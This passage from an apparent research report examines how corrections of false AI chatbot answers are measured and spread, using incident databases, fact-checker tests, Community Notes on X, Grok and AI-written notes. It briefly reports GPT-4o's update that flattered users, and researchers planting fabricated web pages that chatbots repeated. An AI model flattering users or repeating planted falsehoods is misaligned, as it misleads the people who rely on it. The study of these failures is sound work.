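| Notice to affected users | No separate figure | The nearest type is "Incident Reporting", 29.2–42.1% |

These are shares of the entries that mention an action, so the shares of all entries would be lower. Compensation is also rarer than the figure in the fourth row, because that category includes companies that stopped selling a product to the police as well as those that refunded customers.

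The two missing figures, for apologies and notices to users, are the most relevant to people who have already received a false answer. The model did extract apologies. For example, it extracted nine actions from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, including YouTube's apology. But apology is not one of the 32 types, so it was lost when the model sorted the actions. "Incident Reporting" is a poor substitute for a count of notices to users because it can also cover telling a regulator or publishing the results of an inquiry. The extracted actions are public, so another researcher could search them for apologies and messages to affected people.

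Some labels are wrong. The AIID entry on Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, has a restriction label because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended a different tool for summarizing news. The entry on the technology site CNET has no such label, although CNET's parent company had paused AI-written articles after finding errors in them. The labels are better on average than these examples suggest. Two people independently labeled 300 entries, and their labels matched the model's more often than each other's. But the two people and the model had only the names of the 32 types, without definitions, so they could all have misapplied a name in the same way.

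The study also counts an announced plan the same as a completed action, so a reported response does not prove that the organization acted. Some of the recorded actions are not responses. Six of the eight taken from one article were general advice to readers, such as checking the sender before clicking a link. Avoidance is probably more common than it appears in the data, because journalists rarely have anything to report when a company says nothing.

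The categories also make it hard to distinguish fixing a system from helping the person it misled. According to one AIM entry, Air Canada said it would update the chatbot that had invented a refund policy but did not give the customer his refund. A tribunal later made the airline pay him about C$812. In a count of responses, the promised update would register as action by the company even though it had offered the customer nothing at that point.

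### What companies tell their investors

Company filings, like news articles, can be a public record of AI failures. Companies with shares traded in the United States must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can face legal liability if the filings are misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had one filing from before the event and one from after. They checked whether either filing mentioned the relevant type of risk, using a list of 24 types such as discrimination, privacy and false or misleading information.

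For half of the incidents (950), the risk appeared in neither the earlier filing nor the later one. It appeared in both filings for 845 incidents and only in the later filing for 99. The companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves.

False or misleading information is among the better-covered types, in a group where 30% to 42% of incidents went undisclosed, compared with 98% for harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. The paper's explanation is that filings cover what could cost the company money. A false answer can lead to a lawsuit or damage a product's reputation, but no particular person can sue over a general decline in the quality of public information.

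A general warning can count as disclosure in this sense. For example, a January 2023 filing in which Microsoft warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as disclosing the false statements its Bing chatbot later made. Of the 94 matches the researchers checked, 43 rested on a general sentence of this kind. An investor can learn from such a warning that errors are possible, but a user couldn't use it to work out which of last month's answers was wrong.

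The share of incidents without any disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most first mentions of a risk came after the release of ChatGPT, when many firms began to mention AI risks at about the same time. Companies' own failures were mostly not the reason, since only 6% of first mentions came within a year after the company had an incident of the same type. Even after an incident, companies usually left the relevant passage unchanged or changed it without adding anything about the risk.

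The study leaves out most of the organizations involved in AI failures. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 had no link to a company that files with the SEC. OpenAI was not among the companies studied, although it had more incidents than any of them except Alphabet, Google's parent. Because the incidents come from the three databases, errors that never reached the news are missing here too. A company that omits a risk has not necessarily broken a rule. The law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one false answer, however serious for the person who relied on it, is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's value.

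Insurers might eventually learn about more of these errors than journalists or investors do. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared incident database from public reports and their customers' private data. They also want the US government to set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Several of the authors work for insurance companies, which would benefit from better data when setting prices, but the proposal does address companies' reluctance to disclose errors. A business that would never publish its chatbot's mistake may have to describe it in detail to get a claim paid. This would work best for expensive errors, because a bank that quietly reopened a few disputes would have little reason to make a claim. Its chatbot's wrong deadline would probably be missing from the insurers'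 database too.

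## Outside tests of chatbots before and after a correction is published

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing a false answer and making it public. Fact-checkers, journalists and researchers avoid this by questioning the chatbots directly. They write a set of questions with known answers, put them all to every chatbot more than once because the replies vary, and have people grade the replies. An early example is the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. In the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024, researchers collected 300 responses to 100 questions from three chatbots.

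Testers count right answers as well as wrong ones, so they can calculate an error rate, which the databases cannot provide. If they repeat their questions after a correction is published, they can also see whether the answers have changed.

### Full Fact's before-and-after test

From February 2026, staff at the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several AI models neutral questions about false claims and fake content circulating online, including AI-generated images, war stories and supposed royal quarrels. They compared the models' answers before and after publishing each fact check. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, and multiple models gave misinformation after publication as well as before. OpenAI and Google replied to the findings, but X did not.

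After a passenger was nearly sucked out of the window of a Ryanair plane, a fake picture of the damage was widely shared. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that the picture carried an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools and, unlike the genuine photos, showed broken glass across the seats. A claim like this is probably harder for a model to assess than a pure invention, because many news reports confirm the accident and few mention the picture.

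Another example involved videos claiming that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had attacked Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, on live television, and that Starmer had banned him from Britain within hours. Full Fact concluded that the audio was almost certainly AI-made. Its staff compared Grok's answers about the story and found that Grok had fixed one error but added another, so a tester who checked only for the first error would have recorded a success.

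A published fact check therefore does not reliably correct later answers. How much it helps is harder to measure, partly because answers also change by chance. Suppose a model never reads the fact check and gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability each time. If a tester asks once before publication and once after, the chance of seeing a wrong answer followed by a right one is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

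Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim half the time, and testers ask about the claim once before a fact check is published and once after. Even if the fact check has no effect, there is a one in four chance that the first answer will be false and the second correct, so the fact check would seem to have worked. Testers can guard against this by asking many times before and after publication. They could also track similar false claims that nobody has fact-checked yet. If the answers about those improve just as much, a model update or ordinary news coverage is a more likely cause than the fact check.

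For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The results were better than in the earlier trial. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions about civic life. But models sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, or described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

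An outdated answer is much like one that ignores a fact check, since in both cases the model has not used better information that is available. A daily record can show when an answer changes and whether the old error returns, which a single retest would miss. The charity Full Fact plans to publish its benchmark results in full, according to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, so outsiders should be able to check for such reversals themselves.

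### How a correction gets into an answer

A correction can reach a model through later training, which is slow, or through a web search while the model is answering. The second route is quicker, but it works only if the company's software has permission to read the page with the correction, the model runs a search that returns the correction, and the model applies it to the question.

The need for publishers' permission may be a significant obstacle to chatbots picking up corrections. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots about new BBC stories and recorded every web address in 12,600 answers. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, Gemini's two models in 4.1% and 6.9%, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers attributed the differences to publishers' rules on automated copying and to licensing.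 If the BBC corrected a false story, some of these chatbots would probably have to get the correction from another outlet.

Search can also return the wrong page. The Stanford researchers asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi story gave 7%, but one model found an English-language industry site with a figure of 10–12% and answered 10%. In the same way, a model could easily use an English page instead of a correction published only in Hindi.

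Models seem to rate claims well once they have the relevant fact check. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and gave equal weight to each of the site's ratings. Models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Longer reasoning added little, and web search was not enough to fix the problem. When the researchers supplied summaries of fact checks, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

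This comparison favors the models, because a summary of a fact check nearly gives away the answer. It still suggests that the main difficulty is getting the correction to the model. Full Fact saw a similar problem in 2025 when it ran screenshots from misleading videos through Google's image search. Its article *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* lists at least ten clips for which the AI summary failed, including four where the summary repeated a claim Full Fact had debunked. Google attributed the errors to the visual search results underneath the summaries.

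There are few measurements of how long a correction takes to change a chatbot's answers. In one case, Grok wrongly said that footage from October 2025, used by the US channel MSNBC, was from 2017. Two days later it gave the right year, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. The site suspects that Grok relied too heavily on Community Notes, which are corrections written by X users that appear under a post once raters of differing views find them helpful. If so, a faulty correction may have caused the error.

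Chatbots repeat other falsehoods for longer. In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane, a false claim that had first appeared six days earlier. Six of the 11 repeated it as fact.

### Planted falsehoods

When a rumor spreads on its own, testers can rarely tell which page a chatbot took it from. Some testers have therefore invented a falsehood and put it online to see whether chatbots repeat it. If one does, its source is fairly clear, because the falsehood appears only on the tester's page.

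Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and published fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot described it as real, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*. In a simpler experiment, a BBC journalist wrote a blog post full of made-up facts. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews "quickly" cited it as true.

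These two entries describe the timing only as "quickly." Neither gives the number of hours or days before a chatbot first repeated the claim, or how long any chatbot kept repeating it after the hoax became public. The experiments are good evidence that a false claim on a web page can get into chatbots' answers, but the entries contain almost no evidence about how well a correction removes it. To measure that, a tester would need to ask the chatbots about the claim every day from the day the page is planted until well after the hoax is exposed, with search both on and off.

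The OECD treats both experiments as incidents that caused actual harm, but its descriptions don't mention anyone who acted on the false answers. The Gothenburg experiment was designed to be low risk, which seems sensible because anyone who searched for the invented disease in the meantime could have received the same answer as the researchers.

A hoax about an invented disease is also unusually easy both to spread and to correct. No page mentioned bixonimania before the experiment, so a search could at first return only the fake papers. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. Now that the hoax has been exposed, a search for the word should bring up articles about it, and a chatbot that reads them should rarely get it wrong. An attacker spreading a false claim about a common disease would have to compete with thousands of accurate pages, but a fact check would also be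 harder to find among them.

Data voids may explain some errors that people attribute to deliberate manipulation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested the theory that Russian outlets flood the web with falsehoods so that chatbots will repeat them. The researchers questioned four chatbots and found little evidence for the theory. If they are right, publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects could prevent some false answers without anyone having to trace who planted false information.

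### How often testers find errors

For a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). For Grok, the share was nearly 52%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The study also reported a 90% failure rate, which includes answers that the researchers judged biased or badly sourced.

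The newest NewsGuard result is more favorable. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines is useful because many people would otherwise have used one. The weaker result for summaries matters because Google says 2.5 billion people use its AI Overviews each month.

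NewsGuard's figures looked worse a year earlier. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* reports that an average of 35% of answers contained false information in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. The AI news site The Decoder lists rates from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot. These percentages are consistent with a test of 30 answers per chatbot, which would mean that Claude repeated falsehoods in three answers and Gemini, at 16.67%, in five. A gap of two answers isn't enough to rank them, but Perplexity's rise from no falsehoods in 2024 to 46.67% in 2025 is too large to attribute to chance.

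A chatbot with a low average could still repeat particular false stories. Euronews (2025) reported that Claude was one of six chatbots that repeated a fabricated report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Chatbots have probably improved since then, but the 2026 result is not directly comparable because that test covered only foreign propaganda.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran its main test of AI assistants in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, but only 20% had factual inaccuracies, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Poor sourcing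 was more common, at 31%. A BBC test in December 2024 had found significant problems in 51% of answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The drop to 45% is weak evidence of improvement because the newer test covered many more broadcasters and languages.

| Test | Subject | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
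| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | Error, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims | False information in the answer | 35% |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | News | Factual inaccuracy | 20% |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | News | Any significant problem | 45% |
| BBC, December 2024 | News | Any significant problem | 51% |

### Why the results differ

The rates in the table depend heavily on the definition of a failure. A badly sourced answer may still be true, so the narrower rates are better estimates of how often chatbots state falsehoods. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, which is another reason to prefer the EBU's factual figure to its broader one.

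The wording of the question has a large effect. NewsGuard uses three kinds of prompt, as NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains: an innocent question, a leading one that assumes the false claim is true, and a malign request to help spread it. In a NewsGuard test of voice assistants, ChatGPT repeated falsehoods in 22% of cases and Gemini in 23%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. When the prompt asked for a radio script containing the false claim, the rates were 50% and 45%. Each kind of prompt made up a third of the test, so ChatGPT's average for the other two kinds was about

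(3 × 22 − 50) / 2 = 8%

The same calculation gives 12% for Gemini. A chatbot does not mislead someone who asks it to write a script full of false claims, although the script may mislead its listeners. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to people who ask in good faith.

These tests should keep leading questions, because people ask them by accident. *Can you trust AI?*, by the UK consumer group Which?, asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in a tax-free savings account. The real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot advised on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity corrected the mistake. On a question about broadband speeds, Google's AI Overviews got a rule wrong and Gemini got it right, so a test of one Google product may be a poor guide to another.

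Web search can also change the result, because a model without it cannot access a fact check published last week. The best systems with web search do well on recent events. In the Stanford test of BBC stories, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, though they were multiple-choice and had clear answers.

Full Fact reached its models through the developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. This makes it easy to repeat questions but can give different answers from the product that people use. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), a study of how Grok and Perplexity checked claims for users on X, found that versions of Grok reached through the developer interface agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the Grok that replied on X. A test through the developer interface can therefore make a chatbot look better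 than the version people use. Testers could measure the difference by also putting a sample of their questions to the consumer product.

Graders also disagree with one another. Grok's ratings on X matched the fact-checkers' in 54.5% of cases and Perplexity's in 57.7%, but the fact-checkers matched one another in only 64.0%, so 55% agreement doesn't mean that 45% of the ratings were wrong. Refusals also complicate these tests because they keep a chatbot's count of falsehoods low without giving voters an answer. Gemini often declined to answer in the 2024 election test.

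None of these error rates is the rate in ordinary use. Testers look for questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong, because finding faults is the purpose of the exercise, while many people ask for recipes or help with an email. Renault and colleagues counted 1.67 million requests for fact checks in English between February and September 2025, which were only 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots on X. Suppose the bots gave false answers to 35% of those requests and to 5% of everything else. Both error rates are invented, but they would give an overall rate of

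0.076 × 0.35 + 0.924 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07

or 7%, a fifth of what a test of disputed claims alone would show. Developers can measure ordinary use more directly, from their own traffic. Outsiders with a fixed list of questions are better placed to judge whether a correction worked, because the choice of questions is the same before and after it.

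## How many people a correction reaches compared with the original

Few public measurements exist of how many people who received a false answer in a private chat later saw a correction. Only the company can see who received the answer, and company postmortems rarely count those people, let alone the ones who later read the explanation. Repeated tests can show that a chatbot has stopped giving the answer, but they don't measure how many people a correction reached.

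False posts on X are the best-measured substitute for false AI answers. X shows how many views each post has and publishes data on every Community Note, including when it appeared and how people rated it. Researchers can compare a false post's views before and after the correction. Views are only a rough measure of how many people saw a post, because one person can see it several times.

An algorithm scores each note using volunteers' ratings, giving the most weight to approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. Only the volunteers can see a note until it scores at least 0.4.

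### What a note changes once it appears

The most detailed study of views is by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, recording each post's views, replies, likes and reposts every five minutes for three weeks. Notes appeared on 6,757 of the posts.

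The researchers used a method called synthetic control, because posts with and without notes may differ in popularity from the start, which would make a simple comparison misleading. For each noted post, they blended the figures of several posts whose proposed notes had never appeared, for example 60% of one post and 40% of another. They chose the proportions so that the blend had grown like the noted post in the hours before the note. The blend's later growth estimates how the noted post would have done without a note. As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and they correctly found no effect during that hour.

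| Average per noted post | Without the note (estimate) | With the note | Fall in growth after the note | Fall in the total | Implied share before the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | 21.9% | 6.9% | 68% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | 44.1% | 13.3% | 70% |
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |

The totals cover the period from the post's creation to 48 hours after the note, by which time most posts on X have stopped attracting attention. The figures come from the original article, published in PNAS in September 2025. The journal later issued a *Correction for Slaughter et al* (2026).

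Notes made people much less willing to like or repost a false claim, but posts with notes still got most of the views they would have had without them. Chains of reposts also shortened by more than the drop in reposts alone would explain. This suggests that notes had more effect on strangers than on people close to the author, who may feel loyal to the author or share their beliefs.

When a note slows the spread of a post on X, fewer people read the false claim, but fewer also read the correction. This is good for people who never see the post, but it doesn't help those who saw it before the note appeared.

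### How many views came before the note

The two percentages for views make it possible to estimate how late the notes were. A note can only prevent views that have not happened yet, so

fall in total views ≈ fall in views after the note × share of views still to come

which gives

share still to come ≈ 5.5 / 13.5 ≈ 0.41

About 59% of the views had therefore already happened when the note appeared. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other measures. Three quarters of the reposts had already happened, so most people who reposted the claim did so without seeing a note.

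Without a note, the average post would have received 2.89 million views. About 59% of these, or 1.7 million, came before the note appeared. The note reduced the remaining 1.2 million to about 1 million, so about 37% of the 2.73 million views the post actually received came with the note on display. The audience ratio, the correction's audience divided by the falsehood's, was at most about 0.37, and lower if some viewers scrolled past the note without reading it.

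The number of people who saw the correction is harder to estimate. The people behind the 1.7 million earlier views saw it only if they returned to the post, found it elsewhere or received a notice, and view counts can't show how many did. If few returned, the correction could have reached almost none of them, even though a million later views came with a note.

The 59% is an approximation, partly because the blend never matches the noted post perfectly. More importantly, it is based on total views across all posts, so a few very popular posts can dominate it, and the figure for a typical post may be quite different.

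In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) estimated that the average post with a community note would have had 2,222 reposts in its first 36 hours without the note. It actually had 1,792, which is 19% fewer. When they instead averaged the percentage reductions for each post, which weights all posts equally, the result was 14.9%. Both figures are correct, but the 19% gives popular posts more weight.

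Chuai and colleagues used a different method, comparing the change in reposts after a note with the change over the same hours for similar posts without one. In data on 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, they found that notes cut later reposts by 61.2%, compared with 46.1% in the other study. The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different periods and notes became more effective over time. For the months that both studies cover, the estimates are close.

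Both studies found that notes have a large effect but usually arrive late. Chuai and colleagues found that posts took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours, while the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. They estimated that notes would have cut total reposts by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Notes that appeared after more than 24 hours would have made no detectable difference.

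Slaughter and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted posts by how fast the note arrived. Total reposts fell by 24.9% in the fastest quarter, where notes arrived after 1 to 12 hours, but by only 0.1% in the slowest quarter, where they took more than 47 hours. Views of posts in the slowest quarter grew 13.6% more than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped reading, though the new viewers saw the correction along with the claim.

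### Posts that disappear and posts that never get a note

A note can also lead people to delete their posts. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts from 2024 and early 2025 with at least one note. The researchers compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.4 cutoff for public display with posts whose notes scored just below it, because these notes should otherwise be similar in most respects. People were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public, and they deleted sooner when the note appeared sooner. The researchers attribute this mainly to concern for reputation.

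Chuai and colleagues report that notes increased the odds of deletion by 94.3%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 32% increase in the Rochester comparison, which measures probability rather than odds. If users would delete 10% of posts without a note, a 32% higher probability would raise that share to 13.2%, while 94.3% higher odds would raise it to about 17.8%. The remaining gap may exist because the Rochester comparison concerns notes that barely won approval.

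Deleting a post stops it from spreading but also removes the note attached to it, so someone who saw the claim and returns later finds neither the post nor the note.

Most of these results concern posts that got a note, and many false posts never do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examined a year of notes up to March 2025. Its report, *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), puts the median delay between a post and its note at 15.6 hours. An earlier study found 14.3 hours, so the system had not become faster.

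The institute also collected 50 widely shared posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in the fall of 2024. The posts had more than 111 million views in total, but only five of them (10%) had a public note, and the typical delay was 46 hours. The share was higher after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when just over 20% of 50 false posts about the gunman's identity got a note.

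Coverage and delay multiply. If the five noted hurricane posts had an average number of views, and 37% of those views came after the note, then the share of all views that came with a correction was

0.10 × 0.37 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. The true figure was probably lower, because a 46-hour delay is much longer than usual. Fifty hand-picked posts are also too few to say how notes perform in disasters generally.

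About half of the hurricane posts without a public note had no proposed note either, and the other half had proposed notes that never won enough approval. The rule that raters of differing views must agree makes notes more trustworthy, but it also blocks some accurate ones. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US election with the most ratings. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two of those had been shown publicly.

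A public note correcting a post can also disappear. One influencer, who had claimed that Hurricane Milton was a manufactured weather event, asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against the note under the post. Ratings of "unhelpful" surged within an hour. The note later disappeared, so later readers saw the claim without the correction.

### What Grok's speed gains and risks

Grok can answer a question about a post long before a Community Note appears. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied a random tenth of the replies on X from January and February 2026 that asked Grok something like "is this true?" Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. When a post eventually received a note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first sampled question to Grok. The sample probably missed earlier questions in many cases, so the real gap may be longer.

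The 59 seconds are measured from the question, not from the false post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) looked at an earlier sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, from the spring of 2025, and found that people asked it to verify a post a median of about six hours after the post went up. Posts that got a public note got their first one a median of 21 hours after going up. By this measure Grok was still about 15 hours ahead of the notes, but many people had seen the false claim before anyone asked Grok about it.

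Grok also answers questions about posts that never get a note. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample had a public note. Much of this gap is harmless, because Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to be true when it gave a clear verdict, and X does not display notes that confirm a post. But even among posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0% had a public note.

Grok's replies mostly benefit the person who asks. In the 2025 sample, the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, whereas the average noted post in the study by Slaughter and colleagues had 2.73 million views. Comparing a median with an average exaggerates the difference, and the samples come from different years, but the gap is too wide for either problem to change the conclusion. Grok's answers are usually deep in a thread, and most readers of the post never see them.

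This small audience also limits the damage when Grok is wrong. But its members had doubts and were trying to check, and a false confirmation can remove the doubt that would have protected them. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a false post before a note appears. Grok gives 800 of them the right answer and the other 200 what looks like a fact check supporting the claim. The 800 benefit, but any of the 200 who would otherwise have waited before reposting are worse off.

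In newer results from Renault and colleagues, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok's agreement with professional fact-checkers (57.9%) was only slightly below the fact-checkers' agreement with each other (59.3%). But nobody reviews Grok's answers before the public sees them, whereas a volunteer's note must first persuade other people. Readers also often have little to check, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers in 2026 linked to or named a source, and most of the rest referred vaguely to "reports" or searches.

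When a note is added after Grok has given a wrong answer, it appears under the original post, and Grok's reply stays unchanged in the thread. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok could include existing notes in its answers. This would help people who ask after a note is public, but only 5.7% of the noted posts in Wack and Warren's sample had a public note before the first question. Grok would help more people if it posted an update under its earlier replies whenever a note appeared.

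### What AI-written notes have changed

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, though human volunteers still decide which ones the public sees. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the daily number of public notes had risen by 86% a year later. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, so they have an interest in the program's success, but the data on notes and ratings are public.

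SpaceXAI runs the largest AI writer, which in June 2026 wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became public. It predicts which of its notes will fail and deletes them early, so it used only 22% of all ratings, which saved volunteers work. Among posts with a public note, 42% had no note from a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers were satisfied with the AI's version. But some of these posts may never have been looked at by a human, in which case AI has corrected claims that would otherwise have gone unanswered.

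In the hurricane sample, 10% of false posts had a note. If that share rose by 86%, more than 80% of false posts in a crisis would still have none.

AI has increased the number of Community Notes more than it has sped up verdicts on them. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US free-market think tank, covers September 2025 to March 2026. Raters took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict on an AI note and 6.3 hours on a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI system can write a note in minutes, but enough people with differing views still have to rate it. Most notes of both kinds never get a verdict.

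AI writers have become quicker to propose notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026, when X showed AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with notes from both humans and this AI writer, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. X has since opened larger feeds that include posts with fewer signs of doubt, and by June 2026 SpaceXAI's writer was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where other writers also proposed one. Its notes made up 52% of all public notes and got 55% of the views, or about 13% more views per note than everyone else's. Some of this modest gain may come from choosing more popular posts.

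Li and Bakker's AI system wrote 1,614 notes, which raters on the left, in the center and on the right all judged more helpful on average than human notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. The advantage was clear for health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources exist, but small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. Purnell found that 18.0% of AI notes became public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But only 13.1% of Li and Bakker's notes became public, compared with 18.0% of the human notes they were competing with, probably in part because the AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

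However, people can approve of a note that is wrong. SpaceXAI trained one of its note-writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Training on user approval can go wrong, as it did when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users. Community Notes has a better safeguard because a note must win approval from people who usually disagree, so flattering one side isn't enough. But a mistake that both sides find plausible could still get through.

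The more serious risk may be that the checks are becoming less independent. SpaceXAI's writer uses versions of Grok, and X treats questions such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note. Grok may answer a user's question within a minute and then draft the note that appears hours later. If it makes the same error about the post both times, the two will agree when a user compares them. The human raters are then the only independent check, and they may be more likely to miss an error if the note cites a respectable source and sounds neutral.

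A few operators also have much more influence than before. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes that became public each day. By 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI accounts were writing half of X's notes. Indicator also raised the concern that a system meant to draw on a wide community now depends on "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". A fault in one of those accounts could put the same kind of mistake into many notes at once.

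### How far the comparison with private chats holds

Everyone who reads a post on X sees the same page, so one note can reach all later readers. About a third of the views in 2023 came with the correction in place. The equivalent share for the invented bank is zero, because each of its 5,400 customers has a separate copy of the wrong deadline and the correction never appears next to it.

Some AI answers fall between these cases. A Google AI Overview appears above the search results, and people who type the same words may see much the same summary. Google could put a correction there for a few weeks instead of only removing the summary, but the correction would reach only people who searched again. Similarly, the bank could place a note directly under the old answer in a customer's saved chat history, where anyone who reopened the conversation to check the deadline would find it.

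On X, a late note loses most of its possible audience because readers have moved on and X has no reason to show them the post again. A chatbot company that logs its conversations, however, still has the list of recipients a week later. It could in principle reach almost all of them, including people who would never return to the page, although by then some will have acted on the answer.

The company could also calculate correction reach directly by matching the log with a record of who opened a correction, which is impossible with X's view counts. The result would leave out people who used the chatbot without an account and people who heard the false answer from someone else.

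X has a clear advantage over private AI chats in letting outsiders help correct errors. Anyone who qualifies as a volunteer can propose a note under a false post, and the author cannot veto it. When an outsider finds an error in a private chat, only the AI company can attach a correction to other people's conversations, and it may prefer not to draw attention to its own mistake.

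## Whether a correction changes what people believe and do

A customer who reads that the bank's deadline is 60 days, not 90, may accept the correction and still plan around 90 days. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for people's tendency to keep using information in their reasoning even though they know it has been retracted. The number of people who read a correction is therefore an upper limit on the number it helps, since some readers will still rely on the false answer.

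### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment on this effect uses an invented news story from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran a version of it online with 78 Americans:

1. Participants read 15 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one at a time, and cannot go back.
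2. Message 6 implies that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders there.
3. Message 13 tells two of the three groups that there were no such materials. The third group reads instead that the injured firefighters have left the hospital.
4. Message 14 gives one of the corrected groups another explanation, arson. The other groups read that the hall contained stationery.
5. Participants answer questions that require some reasoning, such as what could have caused the fumes. They also answer questions about the facts and about what message 13 said.

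The researchers count how often people blame the paint or the gas. In this version, readers who saw a correction blamed them less often than readers who didn't. Such experiments usually find that corrected readers still blame them more often than people who never heard of the paint, but this one had no such group.

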